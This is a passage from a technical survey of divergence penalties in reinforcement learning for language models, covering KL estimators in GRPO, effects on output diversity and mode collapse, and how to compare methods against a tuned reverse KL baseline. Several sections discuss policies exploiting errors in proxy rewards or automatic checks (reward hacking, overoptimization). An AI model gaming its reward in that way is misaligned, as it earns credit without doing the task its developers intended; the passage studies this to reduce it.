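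Wang and colleagues found that PPO became unstable with forward KL or Jensen–Shannon penalties in the reward. They attribute this to the value function, the network PPO uses to predict future reward. Without the correction, a token that has become 100 times less likely adds a penalty of 461β under forward KL and 64β under Jensen–Shannon, compared with −4.6β under reverse KL. Such large swings make future reward hard to predict.

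For forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and the alpha family, moving the penalty from the reward to a separate loss term gave a better tradeoff between reward and divergence on movie reviews. The signs in the table suggest a second cause of the instability. A penalty in the reward makes tokens that have lost probability even less likely, which raises the penalty again. This could also happen in GRPO, which has no value function.

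### Right value, wrong gradient

GRPO popularized putting k3 in the loss. The table's entry for k3, −9.0, is the correct value for forward KL, not reverse KL. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that, in general, differentiating k3 on the policy's samples gives the gradient of forward KL. The estimator (log u)²/2 is biased for reverse KL but has the correct gradient. Many experiments described as GRPO with a reverse KL penalty therefore use something closer to forward KL on each token.

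The difference matters little while the policy stays near the reference. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, using k3 in the loss and using a correct reverse KL gradient gave similar tradeoffs between reward and KL. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, the two policies started far apart, and using k3 reduced reverse KL only slightly.

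Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested both placements of k1 and k3 on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using four values of β:

| Estimate | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | Stable | Unstable at some values of β |
| k3 | Partial or complete collapse at every β | Stable |

Of the two stable options, k1 in the reward did better. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain, compared with 16% and 4% for Llama. This does not show that reverse KL is the better penalty, because the two options also differ in whether a token is penalized for divergence at later tokens. In a separate code-reasoning test, training without any KL penalty did best.

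GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If the code subtracts the penalties from the rewards before this step, the division can cancel the penalty coefficient β. For example, when all eight answers in a group are correct and earn a reward of 1, the penalties are the only source of variation, so a coefficient of 0.0001 has the same effect as a coefficient of 1.

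Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyze the general problem in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*. With right-or-wrong rewards, normalization makes GRPO maximize 2 arcsin √p instead of the probability of a correct answer, p, so a penalty inside the reward changes the objective in unintended ways. To avoid this, they add the penalty after normalization. In their main tests, Shah and colleagues avoided the problem by subtracting the average reward of the other answers without dividing by the standard deviation.

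### Which policy supplies the samples

Forward KL averages over the reference policy's responses, so the most direct method is to sample from that policy and add the samples' log-likelihood under the current policy to the training objective. This gives the correct gradient because the reference policy stays fixed during training. Estimating reverse KL requires samples from the current policy. Jensen–Shannon divergence averages over both policies, so it is best estimated with samples from each.

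Reweighting can estimate any of these divergences from the current policy's samples, but it cannot account for responses missing from those samples. If the reference policy gives a response 49% of the time and the tuned policy gives it 0.01% of the time, 1,000 samples from the tuned policy have only about a 10% chance of containing it. When it does appear, its weight is 4,900. A chi-squared penalty, by contrast, needs samples from the tuned policy to detect rare responses that tuning has made too likely. If tuning has raised a response from one in a million to 10%, 1,000 reference samples will almost certainly miss it, while 1,000 policy samples will contain about 100 copies.

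Those samples are often slightly out of date, because training code may update the policy several times on one batch or generate new responses while training continues. Each sample then needs an importance weight, which is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) applies this weight to each token's penalty and holds it fixed during differentiation.

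Token weights do not correct for the earlier text, which the old policy also generated. Weights for whole responses would, but Shah and colleagues note that these weights are very noisy for long responses. None of the four options they tested has an exact gradient on old samples. Even so, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss kept training stable in runs that were unstable without a penalty.

An engineer can also sum the divergence over the whole vocabulary instead of sampling the next token. This needs no weight for the next token but takes a lot of memory. Zhang and Ba compute the sum exactly for a small number of likely tokens, such as 32, and estimate the remainder from one additional sampled token.

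### Tokens and whole responses

A penalty can compare the policies on each token or on the whole response. In the earlier example, tuning made each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, which gave the response a log-ratio of 9.8 but a density ratio of about 17,000. The table shows f'(u) − f'(1), which the correct gradient multiplies by β and then subtracts.

| Divergence | Each token | Whole response |
|---|---|---|
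| Reverse KL | 0.049 | 9.8 |
| Forward KL | 0.048 | 1.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.024 | 0.69 |
| Chi-squared | 0.050 | 17,000 |

Even with β = 0.01, the chi-squared penalty on the whole response subtracts about 170, far more than a reward of 1 for a correct answer. A usable version needs clipping or an approximation. But clipping the ratio at 20, for example, takes effect once each token is 1.5% more likely, and all responses beyond that point get the same penalty. The discriminator method for occupancy measures also needs a limit on its penalty. Another option is a milder power of u, as in the χPO experiments.

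Forward KL has the opposite problem, because its gradient contains 1/u, which becomes very large when a long response loses probability. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports severe instability and gradient spikes with k3 on whole responses. The paper favors (log u)²/2, which contains no exponential term.

Penalizing each token separately avoids these extremes, but it also removes most of the difference between divergences. Smooth f-divergences nearly coincide, up to a constant factor, when ratios are close to 1, as *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) also notes. In the example, reverse KL, forward KL and chi-squared are within 5% of each other on each token, and Jensen–Shannon differs only by its usual factor of two. So the choice of divergence matters mainly for the few tokens whose probability has changed a lot.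 Summing token-level chi-squared penalties also does not give the guarantee for whole responses.

Token-level penalties raise a further question: should an early token bear the cost of the tokens that follow it? Yao and colleagues derive the exact gradient for a sum of token penalties. In the notation used here, the amount for token i is

f'(uᵢ) + Σ f(uⱼ)/uⱼ,

where the sum runs over all later tokens j. The later terms matter because an early token changes which text follows. GRPO's usual loss term leaves them out. Adding them for reverse KL improved the chance of solving a mathematics problem within 16 attempts in the paper's main large-model test.

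Zhang and Ba reach the opposite conclusion for long reasoning and search tasks, finding that penalizing tokens for later divergence does not help. Their experimental evidence is a comparison with WARP, an earlier method that penalizes whole responses. WARP answered 10.6% of search questions correctly, compared with 31.2% for GRPO. The gap may reflect other differences between the methods, so it does not show which approach is better. However, the noise in the summed term grows with response length.

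### Forward KL on sampled tokens

Individual updates can be misleading even when the average gradient is correct. Suppose the reference policy chooses tokens A and B equally often, while the tuned policy chooses A 90% of the time. A forward KL penalty should make A less likely, but subtracting f'(u) = −1/u raises the advantage of every sampled token, including A.

With a penalty coefficient of 1, the penalty adds 0.56 to the advantage when A is sampled and 5 when B is sampled. The rare samples of B outweigh the common samples of A on average, but 90% of samples push the policy in the wrong direction. A batch often contains only one sample from a given context, so many updates may pass before a sample of B corrects this. Subtracting f'(u) − f'(1) instead gives every sample the correct sign and leaves the average gradient unchanged. A's advantage then falls by 0.44 and B's rises by 4.

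Chiang and colleagues used f'(u) without this adjustment to train two image generators, Janus-7B and LlamaGen, with GRPO. At u = 1, their reverse KL version subtracts the penalty coefficient from every sampled token's advantage, their forward KL version adds the same amount, and their Jensen–Shannon version leaves the advantage unchanged. The table gives results on ImageReward, a learned measure of image quality that they did not train on.

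| Model and benchmark | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-7B, DPG-Bench | 0.815 | 0.833 | 0.837 |
| Janus-7B, GenAI-Bench | 1.057 | 1.041 | 1.071 |
| Janus-7B, GenEval | 1.124 | 1.128 | 1.127 |
| LlamaGen, DPG-Bench | −0.822 | −0.946 | −0.804 |
| LlamaGen, GenAI-Bench | 0.479 | 0.454 | 0.475 |
| LlamaGen, GenEval | 0.136 | 0.149 | 0.158 |

Jensen–Shannon scored best in 15 of the 24 comparisons across all four quality measures, reverse KL in seven and forward KL in one, with one tie. Most differences are small, and Chiang and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor a search over the penalty coefficient. Jensen–Shannon may have benefited from its lack of a constant offset, or from being half as strong as the others near u = 1. Forward KL did not make images more varied overall, and for LlamaGen, reverse KL produced the largest perceptual differences between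 images on all three benchmarks.

The paper's reverse KL baseline also differs from common GRPO code, which uses the k3 estimator. Differentiating k3 gives 1 − 1/u, which is the forward KL gradient coefficient with the adjustment already included.

### Limits on each update

PPO and GRPO also limit how much the policy changes in each update. They compare each token's probability under the current policy with its probability under the policy that generated the batch, and clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio of the two beyond a set range, often around 20% in either direction. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) describes this clipping and the penalty toward the reference policy as separate parts of GRPO. Some methods keep only the clipping, as *DyJR* (2026) does in its GRPO loss.

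Clipping cannot replace the reference penalty, because small changes accumulate. If a token's probability ratio to the previous policy is 1.2 in each of 50 rounds, its ratio to the reference policy reaches about 9,100. Replacing the clip with another divergence changes how smoothly training runs but does not limit the total distance from the reference policy.

As an intermediate option, Zhang and Ba penalize divergence from a reference policy whose parameters are a moving average of the trained policy's past parameters. The average moves 1% of the way toward the current policy every ten steps, so the starting parameters' weight in it halves after about 690 steps. On seven question-answering datasets with a search engine, this raised GRPO's average accuracy from 31.2% to 34.8%. Adding their more exact penalty raised it further, to 36.4% with reverse KL and 42.3% with forward KL.

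Adding a term to reverse KL that shifts probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones raised its accuracy to 42.5% and eliminated forward KL's advantage. The forward KL run also used half the learning rate. These gains show that updating the reference policy during training can help when rewards are reliable. With a learned reward, however, the reference policy gradually follows the trained policy toward any reward errors it exploits. The chi-squared guarantees require a fixed reference policy, because the data that limit the reward model's errors came from that policy.

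## Effects on output diversity

Reinforcement learning tends to improve a model's answers but also makes its answers to the same prompt more alike. Researchers disagree about how much of this loss of diversity comes from the reverse KL penalty, partly because they measure diversity differently.

### Wording, strategy and pass@k

Variety of wording is how much the text changes from one response to the next. Entropy and Self-BLEU mostly measure this kind of variety. In the f-DPO experiments, which used these metrics, forward KL gave the most varied text. Variety of strategy is the range of methods a model uses, such as solving a geometry problem with coordinates or with similar triangles. Two responses can use the same method without sharing a sentence, so measuring variety of strategy requires sorting responses by method before counting the methods.

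*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over problems. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that always solves each problem with the same method therefore has a perfect pass@k but no variety of strategy.

Pass@k falls when a model stops solving some problems altogether. Suppose a base model solves one problem 40% of the time and another 5% of the time, and tuning changes these rates to 100% and 0%. Pass@1 rises from 22.5% to 50%, but pass@64 falls from 98% to 50%.

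### The mode-seeking argument and an objection

KL-penalized training minimizes the reverse KL from the policy to a target distribution. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss of diversity to this objective. Reverse KL heavily penalizes responses that are unlikely under the target, but it hardly penalizes a policy for ignoring some of the target's modes (separate groups of likely responses). Forward KL becomes large when the policy neglects a mode, so it favors covering all of them, even if the policy then produces some poor responses.

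GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, object that this reasoning applies to policies too simple to match the target. A flexible policy can match it using either direction of KL, so the policy is only as varied as the target. With a reverse KL penalty, the target's log-odds between two responses are

log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

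Diversity then depends on β, the reward gap and the reference probabilities. In one simulation, two good responses have rewards of 0.75 and 1 and reference log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95. The formula predicts that the optimal policy switches from favoring the first to favoring the second when β falls below 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. The simulated switch occurred between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

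Maximizing reward with a forward KL penalty is not equivalent to minimizing forward KL to any fixed target, so the mass-covering argument doesn't automatically apply to this penalty.

### Two correct answers, one of them rare

Suppose the reference policy solves a problem by algebra 30% of the time and by geometry 1% of the time, and is wrong the other 69%. Both solutions earn a reward of 1, and wrong answers earn 0. These are the optimal policies at β = 0.1:

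| Penalty | Algebra | Geometry | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 96.8% | 3.2% | 0.01% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 96.8% | 3.2% | 0.002% |
| Chi-squared | 96.8% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Forward KL | 90.3% | 3.0% | 6.7% |

The odds of algebra to geometry solutions stay at 30 to 1 in every row. The general solution from the link function gives equally rewarded responses the same density ratio, so none of these divergences favors the rarer geometry solution. Forward KL preserves more of the reference policy's behavior here by keeping more of its wrong answers.

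Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. GX-Chen and colleagues call a policy multimodal only if every high-reward response has a high probability, and by that standard all four policies have collapsed. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but only in the sense that no response's probability falls to exactly zero. Geometry has become three times as common as it was under the reference policy.

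The optimal policy cannot have a lower pass@k than the reference policy on a training problem with a correct 0–1 reward. The penalty is zero for the reference policy, so a policy with a lower success rate would score worse on the penalized objective. If pass@k falls below the reference policy's on such a problem, training has not reached the optimal policy.

### Policies that cannot fit the target

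*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) explains one way that training can reduce diversity. As β approaches zero with right-or-wrong rewards, the target approaches the *filtered model*, which is the reference policy restricted to correct answers, with their relative proportions unchanged. A real model may be unable to reproduce this distribution. A small β then favors the policy that makes the fewest mistakes among those the model can represent, even if that policy nearly always gives the same answer.

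In Dymetman's toy example, the filtered model gives the three correct answers probabilities of 20%, 44% and 36%. One candidate policy keeps these proportions but is wrong 7% of the time. Another gives 88% of its probability to the third answer and is wrong 2% of the time. The more concentrated policy scores higher on the penalized objective whenever β is below about 0.064.

The mode-seeking argument thus survives in a narrower form, for models that cannot fit their target. A very small β also brings little benefit. From the exponential solution, the β at which the target reaches a success rate of μ is

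β = 1 / [log(μ/(1 − μ)) − log(A/(1 − A))],

where A is the reference policy's success rate. In the algebra and geometry example, A is 31%, and a β of 0.185 is already enough for 99% success. Reducing β to 0.001 leaves the target almost unchanged but greatly increases the pressure on a limited model to concentrate.

Raising β also has a drawback. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that a KL coefficient of 0.04 in GRPO delayed training collapse but gave substantially lower accuracy than the paper's method, which varies the prompts.

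Reverse KL cannot be used when the target is a model with every wrong answer filtered out, so Kruszewski and colleagues trained toward this target with a range of alpha divergences. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter theorem prover on 10,000 problems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, and tested it on 200 others. Settings near forward KL gave the highest pass@256 of all the methods they compared, and settings near reverse KL gave the highest pass@1. Changing one parameter, alpha, therefore moved the model along a tradeoff between reliability and coverage.

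### DPH-RL

*The Choice of Divergence* makes the strongest experimental case for other divergences in reasoning training. Before training, its method, DPH-RL, has the base model attempt each problem eight times and separates the problems the model nearly always solves from the rest. Training then applies a forward KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty to the first group, using stored correct answers from the base model. On the harder problems, the policy can change without a penalty.

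The next table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on BIRD, a set of database questions that the model answers by writing SQL queries. Spider is another SQL benchmark. The last column averages six mathematics benchmarks, with 8 to 64 attempts per problem. DAPO is a variant of GRPO, and neither used a penalty here.

| Training | BIRD, one answer | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, one answer | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, pass@k |
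|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| DAPO | 60.0% | 69.0% | 71.1% | 76.7% | 52.6% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

On BIRD itself, forward KL was no better than reverse KL at pass@16, and every trained model scored below the base model. DPH-RL's advantage was much larger on tasks outside the training data, where it lost less of the base model's existing abilities.

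The paper also trained two models on mathematics and averaged the results over seven benchmarks:

| Model and measure | Base | GRPO | Reverse KL | DPH-RL, forward KL | DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, one attempt | 20.0% | 20.9% | 20.1% | 21.3% | 22.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pass@k | 55.1% | 51.8% | 49.6% | 54.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one attempt | 22.3% | 41.4% | 40.6% | 41.4% | 42.3% |
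| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pass@k | 65.4% | 67.7% | 68.0% | 70.4% | 70.7% |

DPH-RL improved pass@k by about two to five points over GRPO and reverse KL, with smaller gains on single attempts. With a 32-billion-parameter SQL model, the Jensen–Shannon version raised pass@16 on BIRD from the base model's 79.8% to 81.9%, while GRPO lowered it to 78.8%.

To examine strategy more directly, the paper built a base model that answered SQL questions in five styles and counted the styles in 32 samples per question. After GRPO with reverse KL, most answers used a single style, while forward KL preserved much more variety. The paper identified styles by how each answer began, so the counts may reflect presentation as much as method. The reverse KL optimum would preserve the original proportions if all the styles were equally successful, but at the paper's coefficient of 0.01, a five-percentage-point advantage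 in success rate multiplies a style's odds by e⁵, or about 148.

These experiments do not isolate the effect of the divergence. The reverse KL baseline penalized the policy on every problem, while DPH-RL penalized it only on problems the base model could already solve and also trained it on correct answers from that model. The baseline also followed the standard GRPO implementation. If it therefore used the k3 estimator in the loss, its gradient was closer to that of forward KL, averaged over the policy's own samples. In that case, the source of the samples and the choice of problems may explain more of the gain than the direction of KL.

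The choice of problems did have a large effect. When the Jensen–Shannon version used all the problems in both sets, pass@16 on BIRD rose from 72.4% to 76.6%, but accuracy with one answer fell from 62.8% to 57.4%.

Forward KL preserves whatever its samples contain, and in DPH-RL those samples are the model's own earlier answers. This is compatible with the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which credits reverse KL with preserving a model's earlier knowledge, because the textbook compares reinforcement learning with supervised training on a new task, where forward KL pulls the model toward the new data.

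### A comparison that favors reverse KL

Yao and colleagues compared forward and reverse KL using FRPO, their method that penalizes each token for later divergence. Reverse KL worked better when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems. The table gives pass@16 with the k3 form of each penalty. The k3 form is never negative, so its future terms always push the policy in the same direction. To counter this, they also tried subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the average future penalty (last two columns).

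| Benchmark | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Forward KL with baseline | Reverse KL with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.6% | 84.8% | 75.2% | 68.3% |
| AIME24 | 22.3% | 32.2% | 20.7% | 20.6% |
| AIME25 | 18.9% | 11.8% | 10.5% | 19.9% |
| AMC23 | 70.6% | 79.2% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 53.1% | 58.6% | 52.5% | 54.1% |
| MinervaMath | 46.4% | 48.0% | 46.9% | 47.8% |

Without the baseline, reverse KL led on five of the six benchmarks, by 4.6 points on average. Subtracting the baseline lowered reverse KL's scores by about the same amount, so the details of the estimate mattered as much as the direction of the KL. Yao and colleagues suggest that forward KL kept entropy higher than is useful for mathematics. If so, more varied text came with a lower chance of solving a problem in 16 attempts.

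The two papers tested different methods under the name "forward KL". DPH-RL draws answers from the base model, so it can restore a solution that the policy has stopped producing. FRPO can't do this because it only reweights the policy's own samples. FRPO also applies the penalty to problems the base model usually gets wrong, where forward KL preserves mistakes. The FRPO comparison used only one small model, so it is weak evidence against DPH-RL but good evidence that forward KL does not always improve pass@k.

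### When reward gaps outweigh the penalty

*All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves that a fixed penalty cannot guarantee variety. It assigns two responses to the same strategy if a training update that favors one also favors the other, and both react similarly to updates from the remaining responses. On MATH-500, these groups matched recognizable solution methods.

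The theorem models training as a choice among strategies with fixed rewards and a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty of strength β. For any share below 100%, the best strategy receives at least that share once its reward lead divided by β exceeds some finite threshold.

Link functions give the size of the threshold. Suppose one strategy starts with 10% of the probability and all the others have the same, lower reward. It ends up with 99% when the reward gap divided by β reaches these values:

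| Penalty | Reward gap divided by β |
|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon | 4.4 |
| Reverse KL | 6.8 |
| Chi-squared | 9.9 |
| Forward KL | 90 |

(Jensen–Shannon again has twice its usual scale.) If a strategy's reward is its success rate and β is 0.01, a lead of about 7 percentage points is enough to concentrate outputs on that strategy under reverse KL, compared with 90 points under forward KL. Concentration therefore still occurs under forward KL if the lead is large enough. The theorem does not rule out preventing this in a particular task by choosing a β large enough for its reward gaps, though a large β also limits improvement.

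Huang, Xu and Li argue that the winning strategy usually does not solve every problem, so concentrating on it can do harm. They prove in a second theorem that, without a penalty, GRPO and two of its variants concentrate on one strategy with high probability under certain conditions on the learning rate and response length. A third theorem gives a minimum number of usable strategies, which grows with the number of test problems and with accuracy. They conclude that training eventually removes strategies the model needs, and accuracy drops sharply.

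The experiments show such drops in Qwen and Phi models under five training methods, including GRPO with a KL penalty and GRPO with a Jensen–Shannon penalty. The evidence for the minimum number of strategies is weaker. Every model tested satisfied the bound, but its unspecified constant makes it hard to violate.

The proposed remedy, Mesh Learning, changes the training prompts and the loss. Another language model generates several solution methods for each problem, the policy tries each one, and an added loss term keeps any method from improving much faster than the others. This raised accuracy over strong baselines by up to 13.4 points for Qwen and 11.5 for Phi.

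### Changing the reward

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes mode collapse to the reward objective itself. In an idealized form of training, each outcome's log-probability changes at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward. The log-odds between two outcomes therefore change at a rate equal to the difference in their rewards, so the outcome with the highest reward eventually gets almost all the probability, even if its advantage is tiny.

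The paper's remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward r by its current probability π. The method works if training treats the π in the denominator as fixed. Otherwise, the average of r/π over the policy's outcomes is the sum of all rewards, which no policy can change. With the denominator fixed, the update follows the gradient of Σ r log π, whose maximum gives each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. This is equivalent to minimizing the forward KL from that reward-proportional distribution to the policy. In the algebra and geometry example, both solutions would get 50%. The paper then uses a KL penalty only to move the policy from this distribution toward the reference.

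GX-Chen and colleagues keep the KL penalty and adjust the reward to cancel the reference policy's preferences. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), chooses an anchor z, the likeliest response under the reference policy among those whose reward reaches a threshold. Every response y that reaches the threshold then gets the reward

r(z) + β[log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)].

In the example at β = 0.1, algebra is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while geometry's reward rises to 1 + 0.1 log 30, or 1.34. The extra 0.34 exactly offsets the 30-to-1 odds, so the optimal policy uses each method half the time. A project page for the work, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), reports greater diversity with no loss of quality for language models and for a model that designs molecules. Both directions of KL worked with the method and failed without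 it.

### Diversity and reward exploitation

Whether a more diverse policy exploits errors in the proxy reward less depends on how diversity is measured. In the original example with a common, a good and an overrated response, the optimal policies with a proxy reward of 0.451 have an entropy of 0.79 nats under chi-squared, 0.75 under reverse KL and 0.69 under forward KL. The overrated response's share rises in the same order, from 6.8% to 11.3%, so the policy with the highest entropy exploits the error least. But forward KL keeps the most probability on the common response, so if diversity means preserving what the reference policy usually does, the most diverse policy exploits the error most.

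Remedies that change the reward can also help or hurt. With β = 0.5 and a threshold of 1, MARA cuts the overrated response's share from 72% to 30%, because it replaces the inflated reward of 3 with one based on the good response. If the proxy had instead given both responses a reward of 1, the overrated one would get 4.5% under ordinary reverse KL and 30% under MARA. MARA spreads probability evenly over everything the proxy accepts, so a wrongly accepted response is no longer held down by being rare under the reference policy.

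A higher pass@k is useful only if something can identify the correct attempt. Lean does this reliably for proofs, but a learned reward model may select a response that it scores too highly, and a more varied set of candidates includes more kinds of response that it could score wrongly.

According to *SAGE* (2026), earlier work on reasoning models shows that removing the KL penalty, using forward KL or switching to another f-divergence can improve pass@k but often destabilizes training, leading to reward hacking or lower pass@1. DPH-RL is a partial exception, since it raised pass@k without lowering single-answer accuracy in most of its tests. However, DPH-RL, FRPO and the Lean experiments all used automatic checks as rewards and did not measure how often the policy exploited flaws in those checks. Even the SQL check can accept a wrong query, because it compares query results and a wrong query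 sometimes returns the right one.

To test the link, researchers would need to train policies with different divergences on the same imperfect reward, choosing each β so that all the policies reach the same proxy reward, and then measure how varied the policies' strategies are and how much true reward they earn.

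## Comparisons with a well-tuned reverse KL baseline

Many of the experiments that favor another divergence tested reverse KL at only one or two penalty strengths, so they don't show whether the alternative would still do better if reverse KL were tuned as carefully.

### What a fair comparison needs

Each method needs its own search over β, because the best value varies widely even for a single method. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tuned DPO for six combinations of model and task in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. The best β was 0.003 for Llama 3.1 8B on general instructions and 0.1 for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. Fixing β at 0.1, as the f-DPO experiments did, may therefore give DPO a coefficient about 30 times too large.

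The learning rate needs tuning along with β. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that collapsed under DPO at β = 0.05, ending its answers with counting sequences or endless repetition. Raising β to 0.2 fixed this. But the learning rate was 20 times the highest that Gorbatovski and colleagues used for DPO. At their lower rates, β values well below 0.05 worked best for general instructions, so the weak penalty may not have been the only cause of the collapse.

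Tuning budgets should be equal because the best of many noisy results tends to look better than it is. Suppose all settings of a method are equally good and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of 6 runs then scores 1.27 points too high, and the best of 24 scores 1.95 too high. A method that gets 24 runs because it has an extra parameter to search over can thus gain about 0.7 points by luck over a method that gets 6.

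Developers should also allow early stopping for both methods. If one method overoptimizes late in training, a comparison of final models depends heavily on when training stopped. Developers should choose checkpoints by judging generated responses. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a DPO model's loss and its accuracy at ranking preference pairs had almost no relation to its win rate.

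Plotting true reward against KL divergence biases the comparison against the chi-squared penalty, because the reverse KL solution has the lowest reverse KL of all policies with the same proxy reward. The chi-squared solution instead has the lowest chi-squared divergence. In the three-response example, with both policies retuned to the same proxy reward, the chi-squared policy is further from the reference by KL (0.19 against 0.17) but closer by χ² (0.66 against 0.81, without the factor of one half). Comparing policies at equal proxy reward avoids this bias.

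*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives another reason for caution about comparing methods by KL. Best-of-N with N = 1,000 moves only 5.9 nats from the reference policy, while reinforcement learning moves much farther for the same amount of optimization. The two methods look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score.

The true reward must come from a source other than the proxy, and the experiment needs several seeds. If the reward is learned, it is best to retrain the reward model for each seed too, because the penalty is supposed to guard against that model's errors.

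### A higher peak or a wider range

A method can be better by scoring higher at its best setting or by scoring well over a wider range of settings. In the χPO summarization experiment, the best χPO and DPO runs were about equal, but averaged over all six settings, χPO won 53% of comparisons and DPO won 27%.

A wide range of workable β values is useful because developers often cannot measure the true reward when they choose β. But chi-squared's range is wider partly because of how β is scaled. With a reward range of 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the limit on density ratios from 3 to 21 under chi-squared, and from 7.4 to 485 million under reverse KL. Under reverse KL, lowering β from 0.91 to 0.33 is enough to raise the limit from 3 to 21. A tenfold range for chi-squared therefore corresponds to less than a threefold range for reverse KL. Trying β in smaller steps, or adjusting it during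 training to hold the KL divergence at a target, would give reverse KL some of the same safety.

### How the positive results hold up

The χPO experiment used three seeds and an outside judge, but χPO and DPO were trained with the same learning rate, and the reported win rates come from final checkpoints. DPO's win rate peaked about halfway through the first epoch and then fell, while χPO's kept improving. Choosing the best checkpoint for each method would have narrowed the gap between their win rates.

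In the f-DPO experiments on dialogue, every loss had the same β, so the ranking of the losses could change with tuning.

The chatbot experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues comes closer to a fair test. It used nine coefficients and five seeds for each penalty, and a true reward separate from the one being optimized. The chi-squared penalty worked over a wider range of coefficients than KL, but its lead at the best coefficients was smaller than the variation between KL runs.

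The RPO and DPH-RL experiments each compared a complete method with a standard recipe, so they do not show how much of the gain a better-tuned reverse KL penalty would have matched.

### Early tests of the penalty itself

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a reverse KL penalty brought little benefit over stopping training earlier. The policy and the proxy reward model each had 1.2 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6 billion. Runs with different penalty coefficients followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, and a stronger penalty only made the gold score level off earlier along that curve.

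The penalty raised the proxy score at each distance from the reference policy, so a penalized policy with the same proxy score as an unpenalized one is closer to the reference. Its gold score is therefore lower if both policies are on the rising part of the gold-score curve, and higher if both have passed the peak.

The paper warns that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and it used mostly default PPO settings. PPO also limits each update, which slowed the drift from the reference policy even without an explicit penalty. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, though the paper could not explain why.

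The 2024 study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, swept seven values of β for three losses, using Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR. All three losses use DPO's margin m, with reverse KL's logarithm as the link, and differ only in the outer function:

- DPO minimizes −log σ(m).
- IPO minimizes (m − 1)², so it pulls the margin back once it exceeds 1.
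- SLiC minimizes max(0, 1 − m), so it stops pushing once the margin reaches 1.

With weak penalties, win rates peaked after only a quarter of the data. At the same β, IPO ended at a lower KL than the other losses and overoptimized less. At 6.9 billion parameters, it showed little or no overoptimization. The 1-billion-parameter models overoptimized almost immediately under every loss.

Overoptimization thus depended on the outer function and model size even though the link stayed the same. The χPO experiment used the same dataset and a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, a size at which DPO is especially fragile, so χPO's advantage over DPO could be smaller for larger models.

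### Direct alignment methods after tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran the broadest tuned comparison of DPO-style losses, using about 651 GPU-days. They gave every method a coefficient β, tried at least six values of it, and searched over learning rates for nearly all the methods. Every model first went through the same supervised training.

Four of the eight methods are *pairwise*, meaning that the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores. The others are *pointwise*, meaning that the loss pushes the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down separately. SimPO, ASFT and ORPO (here, odds ratio preference optimization) use no reference policy. The table gives each method's best results. GPT-4o judged the summaries, and the last column gives the average over six mathematics benchmarks.

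| Method | Type | TL;DR, Llama 3B | ArenaHard, Llama 8B | Mathematics, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | – | 35.6% | 2.6% | 24.0% |
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2% | 19.0% | 32.8% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4% | 19.1% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6% | 21.5% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2% | 20.9% | 32.8% |
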